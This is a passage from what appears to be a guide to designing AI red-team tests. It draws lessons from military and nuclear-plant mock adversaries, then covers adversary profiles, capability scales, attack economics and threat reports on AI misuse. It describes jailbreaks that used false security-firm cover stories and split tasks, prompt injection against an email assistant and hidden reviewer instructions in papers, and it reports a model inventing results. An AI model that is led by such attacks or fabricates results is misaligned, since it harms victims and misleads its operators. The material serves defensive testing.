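Refloating the ships was a reasonable way to keep the experiment going. Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on red teams, told Jones it was justified because live units still had to train. The controllers' later actions are harder to defend as part of a test. From 29 July, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave instructions on Red's operations to the person playing Red's chief of staff. Staff told air-defence crews to turn on their radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and planned to turn off any that survived.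 A new rule allowed only Blue to start fighting at night.

The scripting increased as the experiment went on. On 5 August, Blue could not assemble enough strength to attack four islands, so the controllers had Red surrender two of them. Blue also failed to find Red's commander. The controllers supplied his location every day until special forces killed him, as planned, on 9 August.

Van Riper had also intended to use nerve gas if Blue invaded the mainland. The exercise director refused because this didn't suit the character Van Riper was playing. Red's staff asked again on 1 August, and the controllers replied that Blue's response would be too highly classified for the exercise. Kernan told reporters that the transport aircraft for the live landings were available for only 36 hours, so the troops could not wait, as they would in a war, for the chemicals to disperse. That is a good reason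 to leave out the gas, but we can learn little from the landing about how Blue would fare against an enemy who used it.

Before the experiment, Kernan had described it as free play and said that Van Riper could win. Afterwards he regretted calling it free play. He argued that an opposing force can think freely but must always act within limits of time, space and equipment. He also said Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an ordinary exercise, and denied that anyone had decided the result beforehand. Van Riper thought the outcome was settled from at least 31 July, and that the event could be presented only as a training exercise.

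Kernan's constraints explain why the controllers intervened, but the later results still reveal no more about how an adaptive enemy would behave. Those results could support narrower claims. For example, while aboard an aircraft, Blue's commander planned a landing and kept in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders, which showed that the communications equipment worked. The organisers also didn't approve everything, since Kernan put forward only two of the four main concepts and held back the other two for more work. But the final report calls the experiment the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date", which is hard to accept when Red spent more than a week following a script.

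### Cyber red teams without enough time

The Pentagon also uses red teams to play hostile hackers. These teams belong to the military services and are certified by the National Security Agency. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, sponsors their attacks on working military networks during exercises. Five of the office's annual reports between fiscal 2016 and fiscal 2021 describe similar problems.

One limitation of opposing forces is time. The fiscal 2017 chapter of DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* notes that most tests and exercises last a week or two, while a real attacker can prepare for much longer. The teams are also overworked. The fiscal 2016 chapter reports that demand for them had more than doubled while many of the best operators left for private companies. According to the fiscal 2018 chapter, a single Army team took part in more than 200 events in a year, and teams lacked the time and money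 to develop new tools.

By fiscal 2019, several certified teams had lost so much skill that DOT&E could no longer use them effectively. They were still certified, although DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* for that year calls their renewal doubtful. Most teams could portray only a moderate or weaker threat, and none could routinely portray the most advanced states.

Even a capable red team needs permission to do damage. In 2011, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the regional and other major commands three years to assess their critical missions under realistic cyberattack. But the commands did not treat cyber defence as a training objective, and they kept tight limits on the red teams. DOT&E's fiscal 2021 chapter, *Cyber Assessment Program*, reports that exercise authorities still seldom allowed realistic effects, because those effects might disrupt other training. As a result, defenders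 rarely had to restore a network or carry on without it.

In its reports for 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2021, DOT&E warned of a "false sense of confidence". The danger is greatest when results seem to be improving. In fiscal 2018, red teams found it harder to achieve their objectives, which DOT&E attributed partly to better defences and partly to teams having too little time to prepare. Judged by the falling success rate alone, defences would have seemed to improve more than they had.

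DOT&E's main remedy, which it called persistent cyber operations, was to let some teams attack for much longer, under standing permission from the command that owned the network. A team that doesn't have to finish within a week can study the network, get in, and move from one system to another without attracting attention. The team reports what it finds, helps the command fix it, and attacks again to check the repair.

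DOT&E reported in fiscal 2016 that this approach had uncovered serious vulnerabilities that more than a decade of short exercises had missed. The details are classified, and DOT&E was judging a programme that it paid for, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was. The finding is plausible, though, because patient attackers can try things that a team with five days has to skip. Extra time doesn't give a team skills it lacks, and DOT&E also funded a group of specialists to build tools and help with advanced attacks. By fiscal 2021, long-running operations covered six commands, but staff were so scarce that DOT&E called the work more "part-time" than persistent.

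### Guards who also supply the attackers

Mock attacks on American nuclear power plants have had similar problems. In 2003, GAO found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tested each plant only about once every eight years, and that plants often added guards or barriers for the tests. The mock attackers had no training in terrorist tactics and carried unrealistic weapons.

The commission wanted a properly trained attack force, and the industry's trade association hired Wackenhut, a security company that also guarded about half of the plants, to provide one. GAO told Congress in 2004 that this cast doubt on the attackers' independence. Wackenhut could lose a contract if the attackers defeated its own guards, and might win one if they defeated a competitor's. The attackers therefore had a reason to hold back at plants Wackenhut guarded and to try especially hard at the others, so results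 from the two groups would not be comparable.

Congress responded in 2005 by requiring the commission to reduce conflicts of interest and to test each plant at least once every three years. The commission kept the company but separated the attack force from the plant guards, and barred attackers from exercises at the plants where they normally worked. Its own staff designed and judged the exercises. These rules stopped guards from attacking their immediate colleagues, but an attacker could still face other employees of the same company. GAO observed three of the new exercises for a 2006 report and found that the programme had improved. At one plant, however, a lapse in protecting the attack plan may have helped the guards do better.

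### Why the same faults recur

Cost explains some of these failures. Skilled attackers are expensive, and a company that already trains armed guards can supply a mock attack force more easily than a regulator can build one. More money would probably have given the cyber red teams better tools and more time. It would have helped Van Riper less, because his force was strong enough to win before the controllers took it away from him.

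Safety limits are harder to remove, and some of them should stay. DOT&E accepts that a cyberattack in an exercise shouldn't endanger people, and recommends using cyber ranges, which are closed networks where a team can do as much damage as it likes. Kernan likewise preferred simulation for testing concepts, because staff can stop it and start again. But a copy of a network may lack the forgotten connections and careless users that a real attacker would exploit.

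The side being tested often controls the attacker. In Millennium Challenge, Joint Forces Command developed the concepts, ran the experiment, brought in Van Riper and judged the battles. GAO's 2006 report on nuclear plants describes a less obvious case, in which Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff removed some weapons from the official description of the threat after the industry objected. This made it look as though the description was based on what plants could reasonably defend against.

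People can impose such restrictions in good faith. A director who has to land paratroopers before the aircraft leave has an honest reason to switch off a missile battery. The email assistant's owner might also have an honest reason to forbid the red team from contacting the accounts department. But the people who read the results need to know about the restriction, and someone other than the owner should record it.

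An independent and well-funded opposing force can still fight the wrong way if its picture of the enemy is out of date. When Dunn wrote in 2020, many of the Army's composite manuals were nearly ten years old. The new country manuals were also behind schedule. She had expected the one on North Korea in early 2021, but *Training Today's Army for Tomorrow's Threats* (Dunn, 2021) listed it as due that autumn.

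Current intelligence helps only if people use it. In Millennium Challenge, Blue's database described Van Riper's use of couriers and his other ways of avoiding interception. The controllers' staff still assumed that once Blue destroyed his main communications, he would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. They dropped this assumption only after detailed briefings on how Red worked.

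## Deciding which adversaries an AI test must represent

In the US Army, an intelligence staff decides what kind of enemy an opposing force should portray. A company that commissions an AI red team may have to choose the attacker itself because it has no such staff. The company with the email assistant can start by writing down what it wants to claim after the test, then work out which attacker could prove that claim wrong.

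### Starting from the claim

Suppose the company wants to claim that a criminal group cannot profitably hijack this assistant. "Criminal group" means a few people who want money and lack a spy agency's resources. "Profitably" means that testers must compare what an attack costs with what it earns, so one lucky success after months of work might not disprove the claim. "Hijack" limits the test to attacks that make the assistant act for the criminals. This excludes a forged invoice sent straight to the accounts department, though it could cost the company just as much. "This assistant" means the product with its filters, logs and confirmation steps, rather than the model alone.

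A claim that nobody can hijack the assistant, or that staff would notice a hijacking, would need a different attacker.

Military programmes often don't decide which cyberattackers their tests must represent. Beling and Standard (2022), in *Developmental Test and Evaluation and Cyberattack Resilient Systems*, report that programmes don't usually have to test their security controls against a representative cyber threat. They describe a Pentagon scheme that does make programmes state the threat they expect, on a five-level scale from "nascent" to "extreme".

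Sinha and colleagues recommend that AI red teams define their threat model as specifically as possible and then adhere to it closely. Adhering to it may be harder, because a team that fails with the criminal group's methods will be tempted to borrow a technique the group doesn't have. If the technique works, the team has found something worth fixing, but it hasn't disproved the company's claim.

### The case for realistic attackers

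Before chatbots became common, researchers were already arguing about how strong a test attacker should be. Much of the argument concerned gradients, which are calculated from a model's internals and show which small changes to an input would most change the model's output. Attackers can use gradients to build adversarial examples, which are inputs altered just enough to fool the model.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence that criminals do this. They found no case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They then examined data from a security company's detector of phishing websites, which could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages in July 2022 alone. Most of these pages looked unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers looked closely at a small subset of the rest and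 found tricks that scammers had used for decades.

The researchers saw only pages that the detector was unsure about, so this evidence excludes any attack good enough to make the detector confident that a phishing page was harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that real attackers may compute gradients and that nobody can yet prove that they do.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for software that detects network intruders, and adds that outsiders can't see such a model's gradients and have no easy way to query it. The argument about access seems stronger than the absence of known incidents, because a tester can check what outsiders can see and query in each system.

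Apruzzese and colleagues also object that researchers attack models while criminals have to attack whole systems. Facebook's spam detector had four layers, and the first ones blocked bulk attacks before they reached the most advanced model. A spammer had to get past all four and might never learn which layer had stopped a message.

They also complain that papers rarely report costs. Of the 88 papers they found on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted human effort. Researchers usually count queries instead, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. A criminal who cares more about time than queries might prefer the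 third-placed team's method.

Language models change the argument somewhat, because people can attack them in ordinary language without calculating anything. ICML's *How (not) to hack AI?*, the abstract of a 2025 workshop talk, accepts that worst-case optimisation has its place but argues that it takes up too much of the research. Meanwhile, researchers have mostly ignored the very common attackers who work on a model over several turns of conversation. A team that runs only an optimisation program may therefore miss attacks that an ordinary user would find.

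### The case for the worst case

Those who favour worst-case testing argue that a defence shouldn't depend on the attacker's ignorance. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference and got around seven of them. Many had appeared robust because they made gradients hard to use, which stopped the standard attacks but not new ones designed to overcome this obstacle. The paper concludes that a defence must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. If a filter on the email assistant works only because criminals don't know its rules, it could fail for every customer once one group works them out.

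Skills also spread, so a technique that only experts can use this year may come in a kit next year. In 2013 *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*, a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that ready-made attack kits cost between $40 and $4,000. *Commodification of Cyber Capabilities* (2019) describes a "grand cyber arms bazaar" in which advanced tools are widely available from commercial, criminal and open sources.

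AI can speed this up by automating expert work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated that the AI of the time increased the risk from seven. It found no consistent pattern in whether AI helped weak or strong attackers more. These estimates come from the judgement of experts and of language models playing experts, so they are weaker evidence than a count of attacks would be.

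A gradient attack can also stand in for an attacker who never computes a gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that a real attacker would follow a similar strategy but pick changes at random and keep the best. On this assumption, a successful gradient attack reveals a weakness that a patient person could find by trial and error. The attack doesn't show how many trials the person would need, which is what matters for a group that can make only a limited number of attempts.

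Published query counts may not settle that either. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* examines attacks on image classifiers that reportedly succeeded more than 95% of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries, and finds that they were less effective against commercial cloud services than the original papers suggested.

### Which claims need which attacker

Worst-case testing is right when the claim being tested is that nobody can break a defence, when the owner can't repair the system later (as with a model whose parameters anyone can download), or when a single successful attack would be intolerable. In each case, the owner has to worry about the best attacker who might ever appear.

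Realistic testing suits claims about likely losses and decisions about which defence to buy first. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that even a defence that stops only poorly informed attackers has value, because such attackers are more common. The email assistant's owner is making a claim about likely losses, since the claim refers to a criminal group and to profit. But the claim should include a date, because the group's tools will improve.

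The company can still save effort by trying strong attacks first. If the best available attack through a malicious email fails, the criminals' version will probably fail too, and the testers can move on to other routes. If it succeeds, the testers have to find out whether the criminals could have carried it out with their own skills, money and time.

### The parts of an adversary profile

An adversary profile is a written statement of what one attacker wants and has. Mateski, Trevino and colleagues observe in *Cyber Threat Metrics* that threats are easier to list than to describe, and easier to describe than to measure. Testers can't do much with a list entry such as "organised crime" until somebody adds numbers.

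This is the profile of the criminal group that wants to redirect the company's payments. The numbers are invented, but a real profile would need the same parts.

| Part | What it covers | The criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the attacker would count as success | Redirecting payments to bank accounts it controls, for a gain of about $50,000 each |
| Skill | What the attacker's people can do | Three people with experience of email fraud and ordinary computing skills, but no AI research experience |
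| Money | What the attacker can spend | $20,000 in cash |
| Time | How long the attacker will keep trying | Eight weeks |
| Access | What the attacker can see, reach and practise on | Ordinary customer accounts with the assistant's vendor, which allow 2,000 trial queries, and the ability to email the company, but no model internals |
| Willingness to be caught | Which consequences the attacker will accept | Accepts losing accounts, but stops if arrest seems likely |

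The company can't see the group's failed attempts because the group practises on its own accounts, although the vendor might see them. Over eight weeks, 2,000 queries come to about 36 a day, or 12 for each person. That is plenty for people who write and revise emails by hand, but the optimisation attack described earlier would use up all 2,000 during the fourth of its 500 steps.

The criminals could get around this limit by developing an attack on a free model on their own computer and hoping it also works on the assistant. The profile therefore has to distinguish queries to the assistant from queries to anything else. A tester who allowed 2,000 queries in total would be simulating a weaker group than the real one.

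### Three scales of capability

Testers can place an attacker on a published scale instead of writing a profile from scratch. In *Categorizing Threat* (2007), Duggan, Thomas and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, designed such a scale so that analysts with secret intelligence could tell a power company which level of attacker to expect without naming anyone. *Red Team Metrics* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2008) describes how Sandia's own red teams similarly moved from labels such as "cyber terrorist" to generic levels.

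The Defense Science Board's scale sorts attackers into six tiers, mainly by where they get their tools and the flaws they exploit. Attackers in Tier I use malicious code written by others, and those in Tier II can write their own tools for publicly known flaws. Attackers in Tiers III and IV discover new flaws, and those in Tier IV have larger and better organised teams. States in Tiers V and VI create flaws, for example by tampering with equipment before the victim buys it. The board treats an attacker's intent as a separate part of the risk.

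Duggan and colleagues rank attackers in a matrix of eight levels, with Level 1 the most capable. They rate commitment by intensity (what an attacker will risk for the goal), stealth and time, and they rate resources by technical staff, knowledge and access. They left out motivation because they considered it too subjective. They assume that money may enhance an attacker's abilities without changing the attacker's level, and they don't count skill bought from outsiders, which fits poorly with a market in which a criminal can buy an attack kit.

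RAND, a research organisation, published a scale in 2024 to help AI developers protect model weights, the learned parameters that make up a model. It has five levels of operational capacity (OC), and Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduce the definitions. Each level describes the resources behind one operation:

- OC1 is comparable to one person with limited expertise who spends several days and up to $1,000.
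- OC2 is one broadly capable person with several weeks and up to $10,000.
- OC3 is ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. It also includes insiders, who have fewer resources but much better access.
- OC4 is 100 people with a year, up to $10 million and help from a state.
- OC5 is 1,000 people with years, up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of what is publicly known.

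These numbers make RAND's scale the easiest to turn into a test budget. But its analysis covers theft of model weights and leaves out prompt injection unless the injection makes a system run code. A group that uses an email assistant to redirect payments doesn't need to steal the weights, so RAND's ratings of each attack's feasibility don't apply to it.

| | Defense Science Board | Sandia | RAND |
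|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Six | Eight | Five |
| Main measure | Ability to use, find or create flaws | Commitment and resources | People, time, money, infrastructure and access for one operation |
| Main omissions | Intent, which the board treats separately | Motivation and purchased skill | Goals other than stealing weights |
| The criminal group | About Tier II | Closest to Level 6 | Between OC2 and OC3 |

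Placing the group at a single level on RAND's scale can hide its actual size and budget. The group has three times the people and twice the money of OC2, so a cautious tester might round up to OC3. This would increase its budget from $20,000 to as much as $1 million and add seven experienced professionals. For this test, it's better to keep the group's actual profile and use the level only as a rough label.

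RAND defined its levels so that each includes all the capacities of the one below, and it acknowledges that this simplifies how attackers vary. Sandia's levels don't always work this way. A Level 7 attacker has more technical staff and more time than a Level 6 attacker, but less knowledge. Which is more dangerous may depend on whether an attack needs expertise or persistence.

An adversary's level also doesn't determine which methods it uses. The Defense Science Board warns that advanced attackers use the simplest technique that will work, partly to hide among ordinary criminals. It adds that the Pentagon's red teams invariably got into the Pentagon's networks using only Tier I and II methods. A red team that represents a state service should therefore be able to use advanced methods but shouldn't have to. States may also lend their tools to criminals, so a criminal group can rise several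 levels without becoming more skilled.

### When an attack pays

For an attacker who wants money, motivation can be treated as a calculation. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers take the cheapest route to their goal and don't launch attacks that cost too much. An attack pays as long as

*nG > C + qL*

where *n* is the number of payments the group expects to redirect, *G* is its gain from each, *C* is the cost of the attack, *q* is the chance of arrest and *L* is what the group would lose if it happened.

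If the criminals count only their $20,000 in cash costs, they break even by redirecting 0.4 payments on average, since 0.4 × $50,000 = $20,000. A 40% chance of redirecting one payment would therefore be just enough.

The risk of arrest may add little to the cost of an attack. Third Way's *To Catch a Hacker*, an older report by a US think tank, estimates that law enforcement acts against the attackers in fewer than 1% of malicious cyber incidents. If the group puts its chance of arrest at 1% and would pay $500,000 to avoid it, the risk adds $5,000 to the cost. Human effort could add more. Three people working for eight weeks would forgo $24,000 if each could earn $1,000 a week elsewhere.

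| Costs the group counts | Total | Payments needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $20,000 | 0.4 |
| Cash and risk of arrest | $25,000 | 0.5 |
| Cash, risk of arrest and working time | $49,000 | 0.98 |

The company could use the same test results to report that hijacking its assistant is profitable in the first case and unprofitable in the third. It should therefore state which costs it has counted. The cautious choice is to count only cash, because the criminals may have no better use for their time.

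Profit also depends on how many companies the group attacks. If ten companies use the same assistant and $20,000 is enough to attack them all, the group breaks even with a 4% chance of success at each. A success rate low enough to reassure one customer could still make the attacks profitable overall, so the vendor needs a stricter test than any single customer would think to run.

The calculation changes during an attack too, because money already spent no longer matters. If the criminals have spent $15,000 and have $5,000 left, a 10% chance of one payment is enough to make them continue. A red team that gives up when the whole project looks like a loss would stop too early.

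Attackers may skip a profitable attack if another one pays better. If the group expects to make more from forged invoices, it will probably leave the assistant alone until the company fixes its invoice checks. The company shouldn't credit the assistant's defences for the lack of attacks.

### Attackers who ignore the profit

Some attackers will accept a loss. On Sandia's scale, the highest intensity rating is for people who will risk prison or death for their goal, so the threat of arrest may hardly deter them. An employee who wants revenge may value the damage itself, and a curious amateur may want only to boast about getting in.

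People who work for a state draw a salary whether or not an operation makes money, and their superiors choose the target. RAND points out that a state can reuse tools and infrastructure it has already built, so another attack costs it much less than it would cost a newcomer. An estimate based on the full price of each tool would understate how likely the state is to attack.

Criminals act on what they believe about the assistant, so they can also misjudge their chances. If the system gives them no feedback, they may keep trying an attack long after it has stopped working. This costs them money, but it also gives them more chances to succeed by luck.

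Most of these attackers still run out of money, time or people eventually. The tester can therefore keep the profile's limits on those resources, but has to drop the rule that the attacker stops when the attack is no longer profitable. A stand-in for a vengeful employee should continue until its resources run out.

### Choosing between several adversaries

The company might also face a state intelligence service that wants to read its email for years. This attacker would avoid redirecting a payment because somebody would notice. At OC4 it could have 100 people, a year and $10 million. It could open far more trial accounts than the criminal group, and it might steal the model's internals. A test with the criminal group's limits would provide little evidence about this attacker.

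A chatbot developer might worry instead about a lone novice who wants help with a weapon. The novice is the model's user, so the attack is a jailbreak rather than a prompt injection. He may have only a few days and little money, and he can't tell whether the model's instructions are correct. Even if expert testers get the model to answer, they haven't shown that a novice could use the answer. The capability scales help little here because they mainly measure the ability to break into systems. Duggan and colleagues also assume that attackers working alone or in very small groups are unlikely to sacrifice themselves, so a lone fanatic doesn't fit their matrix well.

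Most companies can't test against every adversary. One way to choose is the Pentagon's rule of representing the most likely and the most dangerous course of action. A more quantitative method, from Murray and colleagues, is to estimate the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success, then multiply these estimates to get the expected harm.

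For example, if five criminal groups each attack the company twice a year with a 10% chance of success, and each success costs it $50,000, the expected loss is $50,000 a year. If one state service attacks once in ten years with an 80% chance of success and does $5 million of damage, the expected loss is $400,000 a year. On these invented figures, the company should worry more about the state service, even though the criminals attack far more often.

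The result is only as good as the estimates. When Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts how AI would change one kind of attack, they disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the harm than about the chances of success. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. A red team can help estimate the chance of success, but the company needs records of real attacks to learn how many groups are attacking and how often they try.

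## Collecting and grading evidence about real attackers

To write an adversary profile, the company needs to know how many people the criminal group has, what they can do and how often they attempt attacks. Armed forces get such facts from their intelligence services, but the company has to piece them together from public reports, its vendor and its own records. Evidence about who attacks, with what means, by what methods and for what purpose is called "threat intelligence". Analysts grade it before they rely on it, because much of it comes from a single party whose claims nobody else can check.

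Few sources show a whole attack. An AI developer can read what an attacker asked its model to do, but often can't tell what happened to the victim. An investigator who arrives after a break-in can see the damage, but may have to guess whether the attacker used AI.

### What AI developers can see

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google look for misuse of their own models, ban the accounts responsible and publish some of the cases. The companies can sometimes see things that an attacker would never show an outsider. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert influence campaign whose operators used ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports. Those reports revealed how the operators tried to stay hidden.

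Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Anthropic's model, Claude, to develop malware, but only 54 had used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Most of these attackers therefore used AI to prepare an attack, and far fewer used it for the later stages.

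The researchers also gave each account a risk score based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the possible harm. An attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, so a tester shouldn't assume that an unskilled group gets little help from AI.

The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of the rise. They chose accounts they knew enough about to classify by method, so the percentages may not hold for all the accounts Anthropic banned, let alone for attackers in general.

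### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented single case. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into organisations' networks, and it believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group sought intelligence from about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

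The group was well funded and professional, but most of its tools were open-source programs that any security tester can download. It built a framework that connected those programs to Claude and divided the work among several copies of the model. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result.

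Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work. The operators got around this by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and by splitting the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check its results. For example, it reported stolen passwords that didn't work.

To represent this group, a red team would need ordinary tools, a good program for coordinating them, and people who can check a model's work. Giving the team a stock of secret software flaws would make it a worse match.

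### Later cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group's AI agents monitored whether security products could detect its own malware and, when one did, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. The group took email records from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority.

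Another case involved criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. They broke into one software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Their skill was uneven, and one operator accidentally exposed the address of his server. Like the email assistant's attackers, they wanted money, but they made it through extortion instead of by redirecting payments.

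OpenAI's reports also cover fraud and propaganda. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), for example, describes a network that posed as a dating agency to cheat young men in Indonesia, using both an automated chatbot and messages that people wrote with ChatGPT's help.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, describes ChatGPT accounts from Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. In February, OpenAI had reported on a content farm, which produces posts in bulk, and linked its accounts to Rybar, a network of Russian origin. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that the people behind such operations typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

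### What investigators and security agencies can see

Security firms learn about attacks from the victims who hire them. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on break-ins that Google's Mandiant unit investigated, misuse of Google's Gemini model and the company's own research. These sources let Google find attackers who use other companies' models. In one case, criminals had a script that exploited a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool, and they planned to use it against many victims at once. Google warned the tool's developer and may have prevented the attack.

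Google was highly confident that the criminals had used AI to find and exploit the flaw, though it didn't think they had used Gemini. Its published evidence was the style of the script, which had textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and an invented severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code.

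Government agencies can add secret intelligence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* that its assessments combine classified material with industry, academic and public sources. In November 2026 it reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers used agent frameworks originally designed for red teams, running them on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. They exploited known weaknesses, and their attacks were noisy enough for defenders to detect easily.

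Eric Loui, an analyst at the security firm CrowdStrike, describes a similar attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in Johnson (2026), *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attacker named the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without explaining how. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. Loui adds that many attackers use older open models, whose safeguards are easy to overcome, and start a new session when the model refuses.

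These attackers are unusually easy to represent because a red team can download the frameworks they use. Using them means testing with the actual enemy system, which the Pentagon ranks as the best option. The testers still have to match which targets the attackers choose and how long they keep trying.

The same reports cast doubt on the email assistant's profile, which limits the criminal group to 2,000 trial queries through ordinary customer accounts. Google found attackers who register accounts automatically and rotate them to get around usage limits. Anthropic found one who used a stolen access key for about three weeks. These attackers wanted access to general-purpose models, and customer accounts for an office assistant may be harder to obtain in bulk. Still, the company should treat 2,000 as an assumption until the vendor has checked how many accounts one group could open.

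### Decoys, public collections and incident databases

A honeypot is a decoy computer that looks vulnerable but exists only to record attacks. Since nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, almost everything it records is hostile or at least suspicious. It also records failed attempts, which victims often don't notice or report.

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes decoy servers set up to find out how many intruders were AI agents. The researchers planted instructions that a language model might follow but an ordinary attack program would ignore, and they timed the replies to distinguish a model from a person. In about three months they recorded more than eight million hacking attempts and eight possible AI agents. The trial took place well before the rise the NCSC reported, so the result is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a current estimate.

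The email assistant's vendor could do the same with an invented company that has a mailbox, an assistant and a list of suppliers. Over several months, it could record which attacks arrive and how the senders change them after a failure. But criminals who research their victims would probably notice that the company has no real customers, so the decoy would mostly attract people who send the same message to everyone.

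Researchers can also collect jailbreaks that people share in public. *"Do Anything Now"* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, websites and open datasets, dating from December 2022 to December 2023, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. Twenty-eight accounts kept improving their jailbreaks for more than 100 days, longer than the eight weeks the criminal group is willing to spend. The collection shows what people like to share but contains little about their goals, and someone who makes money from a jailbreak has good reason to keep it private.

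Prompt injections are harder to collect because their authors hide them. *Positive review only* (Nikkei Asia, 2025) searched English-language research papers on a public server and found 17 with hidden instructions to AI reviewers, written by authors from 14 institutions in eight countries. Most of the instructions were one to three sentences long, in white or tiny text, and asked for a favourable review. These are real attacks, but the count doesn't show how common injections are on the web. To estimate that, researchers would need a random sample of pages, and they would have to separate real attacks from jokes, tests and articles that quote an injection as an example.

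Incident databases such as the AI Incident Database collect scattered cases and help testers find types of harm they had overlooked. But they depend heavily on published reports, and a company that loses $50,000 to a fraudster may tell only its bank. A lack of entries is therefore poor evidence that a kind of attack doesn't happen.

### How closely real attacks resemble those in research papers

Real attackers' jailbreaks seem simpler than many in research papers. The espionage group lied to Claude about who it worked for. Google describes attackers who asked Gemini to act as a security expert. Neither approach uses gradients or a search program, which supports Apruzzese and colleagues' argument that real attackers prefer methods that take little effort. But the evidence can't rule out optimisation attacks, because developers would find it hard to see someone preparing one on an open model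 at home.

Some features of the research do closely resemble what real attackers do. CAISI found that its attacks succeeded more often over 25 attempts than in one, and Loui's attackers also try again when they fail. The Russian group's malware changed whenever a security product detected it, much as an adaptive attack changes in response to a defence. The group was adapting to antivirus software rather than to a model's defences, but someone who has built this kind of loop could probably use it against an AI system.

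The evidence is thinnest for attacks on AI products themselves, because most threat reports cover people who use AI to attack something else. Google (2026) reported in February that it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by advanced persistent threat groups, which usually work for states. It had often seen private companies try to copy models by querying them at length. Anthropic's September report mentions only in passing that opportunistic criminals' methods include prompt injection against two kinds of AI software.

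None of these reports describes a criminal group that redirected payments by sending instructions to an email assistant, so the company has to build its profile from related evidence. It can take the group's goal from ordinary payment fraud, the form of attack from the *LLMail-Inject* contest, and the use of AI tools from the extortion cases. Each part may be accurate, but the combination is a guess, and the profile should label it as one.

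### Grading a report

Intelligence analysts often grade evidence on a two-part scale called the Admiralty Code. A letter rates the source's reliability, based on its record and its access to the facts. A number rates the credibility of a particular claim, based on whether it makes sense and whether other evidence supports it.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the claim |
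|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability can't be judged | 6 | Truth can't be judged |

Analysts rate the source and the information separately because a source's reliability doesn't determine whether a particular report is true. F means that the source's reliability can't be judged, and 6 means that the information's accuracy can't be judged. Neither rating means that the information is bad. An anonymous post about a new way to attack email assistants might start at F6. The company could move it to F2 if its own testers made the method work, even if they still knew nothing about the author.

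Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign shows why each claim needs its own number. A fair letter for Anthropic is B, because it has direct access to the accounts and published an embarrassing misuse of its own product, but outsiders can rarely check its work. The National (2026) quoted a social media user who complained about this after Anthropic's September 2026 report. The ratings below are illustrative, and another analyst might reasonably move some by a step.

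| Claim | Grade | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|
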